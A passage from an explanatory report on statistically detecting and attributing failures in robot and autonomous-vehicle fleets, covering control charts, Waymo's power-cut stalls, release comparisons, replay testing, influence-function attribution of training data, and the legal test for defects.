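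The earlier analysis also supports the finding of overdispersion. Hong and colleagues fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can change direction several times, and scored every curve with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The spline scored better than the best growth curve by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, but by only one point for Cruise, and it scored one point worse for Zoox. Both analyses suggest that the rate moved irregularly at Waymo and Pony AI. Most of the detectable variation in these data was between time periods, not between cars.

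New releases could have caused it, but so could busier streets, changes in the fleet or different safety drivers. The records don't include the release, road type or speed, so nobody outside the companies can separate these explanations. Differences between drivers may explain much of it. In the main sample of *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), five drivers made 75 of the 308 takeovers.

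This kind of variation becomes more important as a fleet grows. If the underlying rate varies between months with relative variance v, then D is about 1 + μv, where μ is the average monthly count. Waymo averaged about nine takeovers a month, so its D of 2.03 implies a v of about 0.11, or a standard deviation of about a third of the average rate. In a fleet 100 times as large, random variation would be only about 3% of the monthly count, but the underlying rate would still vary by about a third. D would then exceed 100, and a chart with Poisson limits would signal almost constantly. For frequent events such as hard braking, the maker should therefore set its limits using a variance of μ + vμ², with v estimated from past months.

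Newer public analyses cover longer periods but in much less detail. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, mostly known through the press. The slight decline in incidents per million miles was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The paper also finds five abrupt changes in the pattern of California's official records, only two of which appear in the press-based data. Neither these incidents nor the older takeovers can show how much a modern driverless fleet varies from one release to the next.

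### The San Francisco power cut

Robots in a fleet may fail together because they meet the same conditions at the same time and depend on the same services. Identical failure rates alone would not make their failures dependent. Engineers call this shared failure common-cause failure and worry about it most in backup systems. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flooded room, both fail in about 11 cases in 10,000. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which software agents built on the same AI model often failed together, so it is wrong to multiply their separate reliabilities.

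On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

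Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals and reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

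The driving policy handled most of the dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, and that the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time, more cars requested confirmation at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. At 40 requests a minute, every car gets a quick answer. At 60, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 12 minutes. The failure rate per dark light in a small outage would therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a large one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, so outsiders can't estimate how many simultaneous requests would overload the operators.

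Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also message the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars don't need to make a request at each dark traffic light, according to a Waymo manager in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This makes a backlog less likely, but a mistaken message could affect every car that receives it.

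At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars also stopped together in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations.

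### Counting causes as well as robots

San Francisco's power cut was a single incident involving up to 829 cars and 1,593 stops. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area, because it counts each stop as a separate car. A maker hardly needs a control chart to notice an incident that large. Small clusters are harder to detect on a chart because they look like ordinary variation.

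Suppose a fleet's usual four events a week come from two incidents, each involving two robots. The average is still four, but the variance is eight, so the overdispersion is 2. Each incident now adds 2 to the CUSUM instead of 1, so the sum reaches its limit of 10 with half as much evidence. The guaranteed average time to a false alarm falls from 1,024 weeks (2¹⁰) to 32 weeks (2⁵). If the four events instead come from one incident involving four robots, the three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about every 12 weeks instead of every 350.

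The best fix is to chart incidents and separately record how many robots each one involves. For the fleet whose events come in pairs, this restores the guarantee of 1,024 weeks. But two incidents provide less information than four independent events, so detecting a doubling takes about nine weeks instead of 4.5.

Analysts need a strict rule for grouping events. They should count one incident when seven cars enter a closed lane on the same evening because of the same badly placed cones, but seven incidents when the cars make that mistake at seven different sites. Even though one flaw in the policy may explain all seven, grouping them would hide the increase the maker is trying to detect. A recurring problem like this may have led to California's order in November 2026 that Waymo stop driving on freeways. Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101,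 according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

A more detailed model lets one failure raise the rate of others. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a car's perception system in which each module's error rate is a baseline plus an amount triggered by recent errors in other modules. This fitted the data better than treating the modules as independent. The same kind of model could describe a stalled robotaxi that blocks the cars behind it, if the maker records times and positions precisely enough. The e-detector is a simpler option because its guarantee doesn't require independent events.

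### Releases that end before the chart signals

Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, assume that the failure rate is constant while the cars' software stays the same and changes when the manufacturer updates it. A fleet that gets a new release every month therefore has a constant failure rate for at most a month, and changes in season or territory can shorten that period.

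The CUSUM takes about 4.5 weeks on average to detect a doubling from four events a week. If a faulty release stays on the road for four weeks and the chart starts at zero, the chart signals before the release ends only a little over 40% of the time. With two-week releases, the chance is 9%. If events come in pairs and the maker charts incidents, the chance is about 10% even with four-week releases.

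An unnoticed fault may outlast the release that introduced it, because engineers usually build each release from the previous one. A maker that resets its chart with every release discards the evidence it has gathered of such a fault. It is better to run one chart across all releases and start another with each new release. The long-running chart can detect a persistent fault, and the newer charts help show when it began.

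The maker can also pool data from different releases in a single model. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, give the usual form for repeated events:

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)

Each z describes something about the drive, such as the city, the hour or the release, and each β determines how much that factor multiplies the rate. If San Francisco multiplies the rate by 1.8, night by 1.3 and release 12 by 1.1, the rate for a night drive in San Francisco on release 12 is about 2.6 times the baseline. Data from every release contributes to the estimates for San Francisco and night driving, so the maker only has to estimate the new release's own multiplier from its first few weeks.

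Even that multiplier can draw on earlier releases. The frailty model works here too, with a multiplier for each release in place of one for each car. Suppose past releases averaged one event per million miles and varied by a third, the same as Waymo's monthly variation. The estimate for a new release is then

(9 + events) / (9 + millions of miles)

The 9 is 1/v, and it gives the history of past releases the same weight as 9 million miles of driving. If the new release has 8 events in its first 4 million miles, its raw rate is 2.0 per million, but the pooled estimate is 17/13, or 1.3. After 32 events in 16 million miles, the raw rate is still 2.0 and the pooled estimate has risen to 1.6. Pooling keeps the maker from overreacting to one bad week, but it understates a real doubling at first. It works badly if a release contains a new network that has little in common with its predecessors. The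 maker should therefore keep the CUSUM as its alarm and use pooling to estimate the release's event rate.

A spline would let the baseline follow gradual changes in traffic or season. In simulations by Hong and colleagues in which the true rate changed direction several times, the Gompertz curve's error stayed large however many cars they added, while the spline's error shrank. When the true rate followed a Gompertz curve, the spline was less precise. With fewer than about 200 cars, the spline's uncertainty bands also contained the true curve less often than they should have. In monitoring, a spline that keeps adapting will treat a gradual deterioration as part of the baseline, so a maker should fit the baseline to data from before the release it wants to judge.

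Running the old and new releases side by side during a rollout avoids the need for a steady baseline. If each release drives half the miles and both have the same failure rate, each event is equally likely to come from either. If the new release has twice the failure rate, two-thirds of the events should come from it. Detecting that difference with 80% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm takes about 55 events. At two events a week on the old release and four on the new one, this takes about nine weeks. A maker that releases monthly would have planned two more releases by then.

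### Age, release and calendar date

Warranty analysts track failures by the age of the product, but for software the date usually matters more. In Hong and colleagues' growth curves, t is the number of days since 1 December 2017 for every car. A car that joined a fleet in 2019 therefore had the failure rate of 2019 software from its first day.

Tracking the age of the release instead can be misleading. Suppose half of a maker's releases have two events per million miles and the other half have one. The maker withdraws the worse half after two weeks. The average rate falls from 1.5 in the first two weeks to 1 afterwards, so releases appear to improve with age, as the mixed lot of taxi and private-car pumps did. Releases can also appear to get worse with age if a rollout begins in an easy city and reaches a harder one in its third week.

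Robot hardware does age, and a policy trained on data from new sensors may perform badly with worn ones. In their review of AI reliability data, Zheng and colleagues found no data on gradual degradation, although such data are common in traditional reliability work. A maker can look for this degradation by comparing robots of different ages that run the same release in the same week. Suppose robots with new cameras have 5 events in 5 million miles and robots with three-year-old cameras have 15 over the same distance. If camera age made no difference, the older group would have a 2% chance of doing this badly. The maker would still have to check that the older robots didn't have harder routes.

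Changes in the surroundings, such as a new kind of road marking, can also make a software release fail more often, even in new cars. The model therefore needs to include hardware age, software release and calendar date. The maker can separate their effects only if robots of different ages share a release and different releases are in use at the same time.

### When a fix makes something else worse

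Reliability models usually assume that a repair leaves a machine like new or, at worst, as it was just before it failed. The Musa–Okumoto curve allows the failure rate only to fall. Retraining a neural network can violate these assumptions because the same weights produce all of its behaviour. Training it on more construction zones, for example, may change how it reacts to an ambulance. Pan and colleagues warn that an AI system that updates itself can lose earlier abilities. They recommend giving every update its own version number, testing it independently and comparing failures before and after. This advice applies equally when engineers make the update.

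In the invented example below, an update fixes most of the failures in construction zones.

| Situation | Events per week before | Events per week after |
|---|---|---|
| Construction zones | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Emergency vehicles | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The total falls by 5%, which would look like a slight improvement on a chart of the whole fleet. But failures around emergency vehicles, which may well be more dangerous, have tripled. Even a CUSUM that tracks only those failures, with the usual limit of 10 and designed to detect a tripling, would take about 11 weeks to signal. Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses (see the section on recalls) is a real example of a regression, a behaviour that gets worse after an update.

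Before each release, engineers can test the policy on a library of situations that earlier versions handled correctly. Each situation needs repeated runs because the policy may act differently each time. If a new release fails in some situation 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Such tests also miss failures that don't recur on replay, and they cover only situations that engineers have saved.

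New faults can cancel out much of the progress from fixing old ones. If each monthly update removes 10% of the failure rate but introduces new faults that add back 8%, the rate falls by about 22% in a year, compared with 72% without the new faults. A growth curve fitted to the totals can't distinguish this maker from one that fixes few faults but introduces none, although the two have different problems to solve. To distinguish them, the maker has to record which failures come from old faults and which first appeared after an update.

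### Failure modes too rare to chart

Most charts need a failure mode, one particular way of failing, to occur repeatedly. A large fleet may also have a long tail of thousands of modes that each occur once in many years. *The Star's Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches (2026)* reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering new and unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities.

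Suppose one common failure mode causes one of a fleet's four weekly events, and 3,000 rare modes cause the other three. Each rare mode then occurs about once in 19 years. Over a year, the maker sees about 152 of the rare modes, 148 of them exactly once. Fixing all 152 perfectly would reduce the rate of events from rare modes by 5%, whereas fixing the common mode would reduce the total rate by 25%. Reliability-growth curves flatten partly because developers fix the frequent failures first, so each later fix reduces the failure rate by less.

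Giving every rare mode its own chart would be futile. If an update made one of them 50 times as common, it would still cause only one event every 20 weeks. What the maker can estimate is the total rate of modes it has not seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for this kind of problem while breaking codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is approximately

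number of modes seen exactly once / total number of events

For this fleet, that is 148/208, or 71%. At four events a week, about 2.8 would come from modes the maker has never seen.

The maker can track this estimate per million miles, separately for established and new cities. If it falls in the established cities, engineers are probably making progress on rare failures there, even if expansion keeps the fleet's total high. The estimate depends heavily on how analysts sort events into modes. If a car enters a closed lane at night in the rain, one analyst might file the event under "construction zones", which already has dozens of entries, while another might create a new mode. To compare releases, analysts need to apply the same sorting rules to each, preferably without knowing which release produced each event.

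## Attributing a group of failures to a cause

A control chart can show that a fleet's failure rate has risen, but not why. To find the cause, the maker has to identify the configuration the failing robots share, the mechanism that produces the failure, and the design choice or training data responsible for that mechanism. Knowing the configuration is often enough to limit the damage, because the maker can withdraw a release before anyone understands what is wrong with it. But the failure may come back in the next release unless engineers also find the mechanism and its origin.

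### General Motors' unchanged part number

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM admitted. GM had fitted the switch to the Saturn Ion from 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004. The switch turned so easily that the driver's knee could knock the key out of the Run position, which stopped the engine and cut power to the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from deploying.

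In April 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a new version with a longer plunger, which made the key harder to turn. The engineer kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them.

By 2011, a GM engineer who tracked Cobalt crashes had noticed that the airbag failures seemed to affect only the 2005–2007 models, although parts records listed the same switch for every year. In 2012, engineers measured switches at a salvage yard. Most switches from 2003–2007 models turned with less than the specified 15 newton-centimetres of torque, while those in cars built after some point in 2006 met the specification. The engineer who had changed the switch denied making any change that could explain the difference. In April 2013, a lawyer suing GM produced X-ray photographs of two different plungers, and in October the supplier's documents confirmed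 that the switch had been changed. GM announced the recall in February 2014.

Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that keeping the part number had concealed the change and confused investigators for years. The unchanged number was only one reason for the delay. GM's investigators had identified the switch as the cause by about the spring of 2012, but they spent more than a year choosing a remedy and trying to explain why later cars were unaffected. With a new part number, they would have known at once why the later cars were different. According to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*, GM no longer lets one person order a part change without reporting it up the chain of command.

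### What a robot's version record needs

A robot maker can repeat GM's mistake without changing any hardware. For example, an engineer might change a braking threshold from a server without changing the release number. Failures before and after the change would then appear under the same release. To prevent this, the maker has to record everything that can affect the robot's behaviour at the time of each event. It also has to record this information during ordinary driving so that it can calculate exposure for each configuration.

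| Record | Why the release number is not enough |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights and other software files | Two builds may carry the same number |
| Settings changed from a server | They can change without a new release |
| Map version | Maps may update on a different schedule |
| Sensor part numbers and calibration | Robots on one release may see the same scene differently |
| Requests to remote staff, and the replies | A person may have chosen the action |
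| Random seed and timing of sensor data | Engineers need them to reproduce the policy's choice |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Calibration is the record of where each sensor sits and which way it points. If a camera points half a degree away from its recorded direction, an object 50 metres away will appear about 44 centimetres from its true position, which could put a traffic cone on the wrong side of a lane line.

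With these records, the maker can compare failure rates by release, camera batch or city, much as a car maker compares production lots. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a single release (see the section on recalls). Outsiders often have only a broader label. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA opened an investigation and identified the software as Waymo's "5th Generation Automated Driving System", which is too broad to distinguish one month's software from the next.

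### Comparing releases during a rollout

Many makers send a new release to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose the new release accounts for 10% of the fleet's exposure, and 6 of the fleet's 24 events happen on it. If both releases had the same failure rate, each event would have a 10% chance of falling on the new one. The chance of six or more would be

P = 1 − Σ C(24, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁴⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5, which is about 0.028

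Here C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of 24. The new release's estimated failure rate is three times the old one's, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 1 to 8. This is a good reason to pause the rollout and look at the videos, but it doesn't prove that the release is worse.

Software companies make the same kind of comparison, which needs no steady baseline. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes canary tests, in which a company randomly assigns some users to a new version and compares that version's errors with the current version's.

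The figure of 0.028 is valid only if the maker decided in advance to look once, after 24 events. If engineers check after every event and stop the rollout the first time the probability falls below 5%, they will stop good releases much more than 5% of the time. Lindon and Malek solve this with a statistic that works like the gambler's winnings in the control-chart section. For s events on the new release out of n, with a share q of the exposure, its simplest form for two releases is

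odds = [s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!] / [qˢ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ]

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence of events if every possible share for the new release were equally plausible beforehand. The denominator is the probability of the same sequence if the releases have equal failure rates. A maker that raises an alarm only when the odds reach 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks. With 6 of the 24 events on the new release, the odds are only 2. If a quarter of the events kept coming from the new release, the odds would reach 20 after a little over 50 events.

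That is a large drawback of checking continuously, and when failures are dangerous a maker should probably pause on weaker evidence. Software companies collect errors much faster. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a related method that Netflix used to catch bugs before they reached all its users.

### Why the robots should be chosen at random

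San Francisco's harder streets, instead of the new release, could explain the same 24 events if the maker tried the release only there.

| City | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 9 events in 3 million miles | 6 events in 2 million miles |
| Phoenix | 9 events in 15 million miles | Not in use |
| Total | 18 events in 18 million miles | 6 events in 2 million miles |

The new release again has 10% of the exposure and a quarter of the events. But in San Francisco both releases have three events per million miles. The city accounts for the whole difference. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when another cause of failure is more common in one of the groups.

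The maker could compare the releases only within San Francisco, but other differences might be harder to see. For example, one depot might volunteer for every trial and also clean its cameras more often. Assigning the releases to robots at random within each city guards against differences that nobody thought to record, because a robot with dirty cameras is as likely to get one release as the other. In a small trial, chance can still put several bad robots in the same group, so engineers should check whether the events came from many robots or just one. They should also count incidents rather than robots, as on a control chart.

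The maker should also check that the trial ran as planned. Lindon and Malek describe tests that compare the number of users in each group with the intended share. They also cite an experiment in which a data-cleaning step unintentionally removed users from one group depending on their results. In a robot fleet, the equivalent might be a release that crashes the computer before it can save the log, so that the worst failures go unrecorded. Errors in exposure also distort the result. If the new release had actually driven 15% of the miles instead of 10%, the chance of six or more events would be an unremarkable 14%.

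Robots can also affect one another even when releases are assigned at random. If robots on the new release request help from remote staff too often, replies slow down for every robot, including those on the old release, and the comparison understates the harm from the new release. To measure this effect, the maker would have to run the releases in separate cities or give each release its own remote staff.

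### Suspects chosen after the fact

In the staged release, the maker had a suspect before the events happened. More often, engineers start with a pile of failures and look for something they have in common. They might compare 20 groups, such as robots with one brand of tyre, robots from one depot and robots with a certain camera. If each group has 10% of the exposure and none has any effect, each still has a 2.8% chance of six or more of the 24 events. If the groups are roughly independent, the chance that at least one reaches six is

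1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰, or about 43%

A report that mentioned only the suspected camera and its 2.8% figure would greatly overstate the evidence. If the maker divides a 5% false-alarm allowance among the 20 groups, it should wait until one group has eight of the 24 events before naming a cause.

Fresh data provide a better test. Once engineers suspect the camera, they can count only the events that happen afterward. Or they can look for a different kind of evidence, as GM's engineers did at the salvage yard. The pattern by model year came from looking through past crashes, but the low torque was a physical measurement that could easily have turned out normal.

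### Maps, sensors and remote staff

Randomly assigning a release doesn't isolate its effect if another change always comes with it. If the maker sends out a new map on the same night, and only to robots with the new release, more driving won't separate the effects of the two. The maker has to run the old release with the new map on some robots, and the new release with the old map on others. This also shows whether the failure occurs only when the new release and new map are combined. For instance, the new release might rely more on the map than the old one did, and fail only where the new map has a lane in the wrong place.

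Engineers can check whether a sensor is contributing to failures by swapping it. If a robot keeps failing, they can swap its camera with one from a healthy robot, recalibrate both robots, and run them on the same routes. If the failures move with the camera, the camera is probably at least part of the cause. The policy may be too, because a better policy might have coped with the poor image.

Failures are harder to attribute when remote staff share some of the decisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a case from Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. An investigator could attribute the failure to the car's uncertain perception, the agent's wrong answer,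 or the designers' decision to let a single answer override the car's caution, and each explanation suggests a different fix.

Suppose agents answer 2% of requests wrongly. The old release sends 100 requests per million miles, so it receives two wrong answers. The new one sends 300 and receives six. A staged comparison would correctly identify the new release as the source of the increase, even though the agents are as accurate as before. But engineers who looked only at the videos might retrain the policy to recognise buses better, when the new release actually differs in how readily it asks for help. The maker can check whether wrong answers caused the failures by replaying each event with the correct answer and with no answer.

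### Replaying a failure

Replay, which means giving the policy the same situation again, is the most direct way to study a mechanism. Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data back through the policy and look at the actions it chooses. This uses real images, but it works only until the policy acts differently than it did in the recording, because the recording then no longer matches what the robot would have seen. Engineers can also rebuild the scene in a simulator, which generates new images as the robot moves.

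If the maker has the random seed and the exact timing of the data, it can often reproduce the original action. Without them, the policy may act differently each time. Suppose a situation makes it fail 2% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n replays is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so for a 95% chance

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, or 149 replays

A single replay will be clean 98% of the time, so engineers learn almost nothing from one clean replay. It can seriously mislead them because the log includes events only when the policy fails. The policy may usually handle many of those situations, so most of them will look fine on a second try.

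Comparing releases takes even more runs. If the new release fails in the situation 2% of the time and the old one 0.5%, the maker needs about 860 replays of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many is practical in a simulator but rarely with a real robot arm.

Once the failure recurs, engineers can change one thing at a time. They might remove a cone, dim the sun or correct the map, running the same number of replays after each change. If the failure rate falls from 2% to near zero when they remove the glare, glare is part of the mechanism, at least in the simulator.

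### Errors in the simulator

If 149 replays run without a failure, the policy may rarely fail in that situation, or the simulator may have left out the reflection in the camera image that caused the original failure. Running more replays won't show which explanation is correct.

Some causes don't appear in the recording. In one experiment in *CUPID*, a study of training data, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) redistributed the weight inside a recycling bin. The bin looked the same, but a robot arm that had learned to slide it under a shelf-like receptacle failed every time. Engineers who rebuilt the scene from the camera images would have given the bin its usual weight distribution, and the simulated robot would probably have succeeded.

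The simulator's settings can also affect results more than the differences engineers want to measure. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 50 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 43% of runs in clean scenes but only 15% in randomised ones. Engineers can't tell from either figure how often the policy would succeed in a particular warehouse.

The maker can test a simulator on situations whose real outcomes it already knows. If a release failed in 12 of 600 real encounters with a certain kind of junction, but the simulator produces no failures in 600 runs, the simulator is missing something that contributes to those failures. It should also reproduce successes, because a simulator with unrealistically slippery floors would reproduce almost any failure. When a replay suggests a fix, the maker still has to check whether real failures become rarer.

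### Tracing outcomes to demonstrations

Engineers may know that glare causes the failure without knowing why the policy learned to handle glare badly. If the policy was trained on human demonstrations, they could remove one demonstration at a time, retrain, and see whether the failure disappears, but testing thousands of demonstrations this way would require thousands of training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. As *TUCO* (2026) explains, they calculate how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly more. For a training example z and any measure of performance f, the influence is

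Ψ(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ is the training error on an example. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which moving the weights increases that error. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained weights, so H⁻¹ converts the example's gradient into a shift in the weights. The gradient ∇f then converts that shift into a change in performance. Removing example z from the n training examples changes f by about −Ψ(z)/n.

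Suppose a policy with a single weight learns how far from a stopped bus to stop by averaging four demonstrations of 10, 10, 10 and 2 metres, which gives 8 metres. If the training error is half the squared difference from each demonstration, H is 1 and the gradient for the 2-metre demonstration is 8 − 2 = 6. Counting that demonstration more heavily lowers the stopping distance, so its influence is −6. The estimated effect of removing it is an increase of 6/4 = 1.5 metres, to 9.5 metres. Retraining without it gives 10 metres. The method finds the bad demonstration but underestimates its effect, because removing a quarter of the data is not a slight change.

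CUPID extends this from single predictions to whole tasks. Its steps are:

1. Run the trained policy several times and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in those runs, calculate how each step of each demonstration affected the probability of choosing it.
3. Add up these influences for each demonstration, multiply by the run's score, and average over the runs.
4. Rank the demonstrations. The lowest-ranked ones made failures more likely or successes less likely.

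The third step is

Ψ(demonstration) = average over runs of (R/H) × Σ Ψₐ

where R is the run's score, H is now the number of steps in the run, and Ψₐ is the influence of one demonstrated step on one action. Multiplying by the outcome is important because copying the demonstrations more accurately doesn't always make a robot more successful. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead measures influence on the error in predicting demonstrated actions that the policy did not train on, which is easier to calculate but further from success at the task.

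### CUPID's experiments

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three simulated tasks and three with a real robot arm. In one task, the demonstrators slid a recycling bin twice as often as they picked it up and put it down, so the policy always slid it. After the bin's weight changed, CUPID linked the policy's failures to the sliding demonstrations. A policy trained on the data CUPID selected picked the bin up more often and succeeded 84–88% of the time.

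In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the training data, horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background, and the policy partly learned to use the background as its cue. It succeeded in 44% of runs in front of a white background. A competing method that compared successful and failed runs attributed the failures to the book on top, which was present in them but had not caused the mistake. CUPID identified the training examples of horizontal pulls in front of white, and removing such examples raised success to 84%.

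This is good evidence that the method can find a misleading pattern in training data. But with only 25 runs per policy, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 24–65% for the original policy and 64–95% for the retrained one. The experiments also used fewer than 200 demonstrations with a few strong causes built in, whereas a failure in a commercial fleet might come from a slight bias across millions of examples.

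CUPID ranks demonstrations by their effect on success, not by how skilful they look. A variant that also rewarded consistent demonstrations did better at tying a rope but worse with the bin, because picking up the bin involved more varied movements than sliding it. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse, so a low rank doesn't prove that a demonstration is harmful.

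### Limits for rare failures

CUPID's rankings settled after 25 to 100 runs, depending on the task, but the policies in those tests failed often. If a policy fails once in 100,000 attempts, 100 ordinary runs will almost certainly contain no failures to explain. The maker could instead use simulator replays of one troublesome situation. At a failure rate of 2%, it would need about 2,500 replays to collect 50 failures, and the ranking would apply only to that situation. Any errors in the simulator would also affect the ranking.

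The amount of computing required was another obstacle. Agia and colleagues say that scoring a full set of demonstrations takes about as much computing as training the policy. Their policies were small, and the standard calculation needs far more computing for models with billions of weights. ATHENA reduces this by compressing the gradients and keeping only the main directions in which they vary. For 50 tasks, this cut the time from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26.

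On six real-robot tasks, a policy trained on the two-thirds of demonstrations that ATHENA selected succeeded in 68% of 150 runs. A policy trained on a random two-thirds succeeded in 50%, so ATHENA's rankings contained useful information. Training on all the demonstrations gave 60%, and the improvement over that result could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues examined only the demonstrations used to adapt an existing model to these tasks, so the method could miss a fault from the model's earlier, much larger training set.

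Influence scores also can't identify missing data as the cause of a failure. If no demonstration shows a police officer directing traffic by hand, the method will still rank the existing demonstrations, even though the failure comes from the lack of such an example. And if a policy was also trained in simulation, its faults may come from the reward that engineers chose rather than from any demonstration.

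The mathematics assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, with a smooth, bowl-shaped curve around it. Large networks don't satisfy this exactly. CUPID also adds up the effects of demonstrations one by one, so it can miss two that are harmful only together. One can test such a method by planting bad demonstrations and seeing whether it finds them, as *IF-CPS* (2026) does on small control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. For a real failure, the maker should retrain once without the suspected examples and once with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead. Retraining alone can change a policy's behaviour, so only a difference between the two retrained policies would support the explanation.

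### Explanations from internal features

Another approach is to look inside the network for the mechanism behind a failure. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a video can't show whether the policy made an error in locating the bowl or in timing the grasp. The detector that Ahmed and colleagues built from nameable internal features is meant to distinguish the two. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, the detector reports a timing error.

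A feature might accompany an action without causing it, so Ahmed and colleagues forced single features to stay on while a simulated robot worked. In one policy, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 movement features. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features had little effect. In another policy, the arm moved along the expected axis but in the opposite direction. The features therefore affected the arm's movements, but their names alone didn't predict which way it would move.

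The explanations of failures were much less reliable. A language model used the features to write a short diagnosis of each failure. For the first policy, only 15 of 48 diagnoses named the right type of failure. On a real robot, the diagnosis was right for 3 of the 8 failures that Ahmed and colleagues could score. The model often confused failing to pick up a lid with failing to put it in place, because features for holding the lid briefly activated even when the robot had never grasped it.

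A maker could use such a diagnosis to choose which replays to run first, but shouldn't use it to assign a cause. If "gripper near bowl" never came on, for example, engineers could move the simulated bowl a few centimetres at a time and see whether the gripper still closes at the same point.

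## How regulators decide that a pattern of failures is a defect

The US government can require a recall without knowing the cause of a failure, although engineers need to know the cause to fix it properly. The 1966 vehicle safety law defines defects to include flaws in performance as well as in construction, components and materials. It requires the maker to act if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, but Congress didn't specify what failure rate or number of accidents makes a risk unreasonable. Courts have since developed a test in cases about wheels, carburetors and other mechanical parts, and NHTSA now applies it to driving software.

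### The Wheels decision

The leading case concerns three-piece wheels on General Motors pickup trucks. GM fitted about 810,000 of them to some 200,000 trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about an accident that had injured someone. GM said its records showed 53 failures, and blamed owners for overloading their trucks with campers. The agency disagreed and in 1970 directed GM to notify the owners. GM refused, and the government sued.

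In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a case about wheel failures, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a vehicle or part is defective when it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count. The court rejected the trial court's view that a large number of failures made the wheels defective, whatever the cause. It also rejected GM's argument that only failures within the weight limits in its owner's manual should count.

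The court also settled who has to prove what:

1. The government shows a significant number of failures and rules out age and wear as the cause. If the part should last as long as the vehicle, the number of failures is enough.
2. The court then presumes that the failures happened in normal operation.
3. The maker can defend itself by proving that extreme, unforeseeable misuse or neglect caused them.

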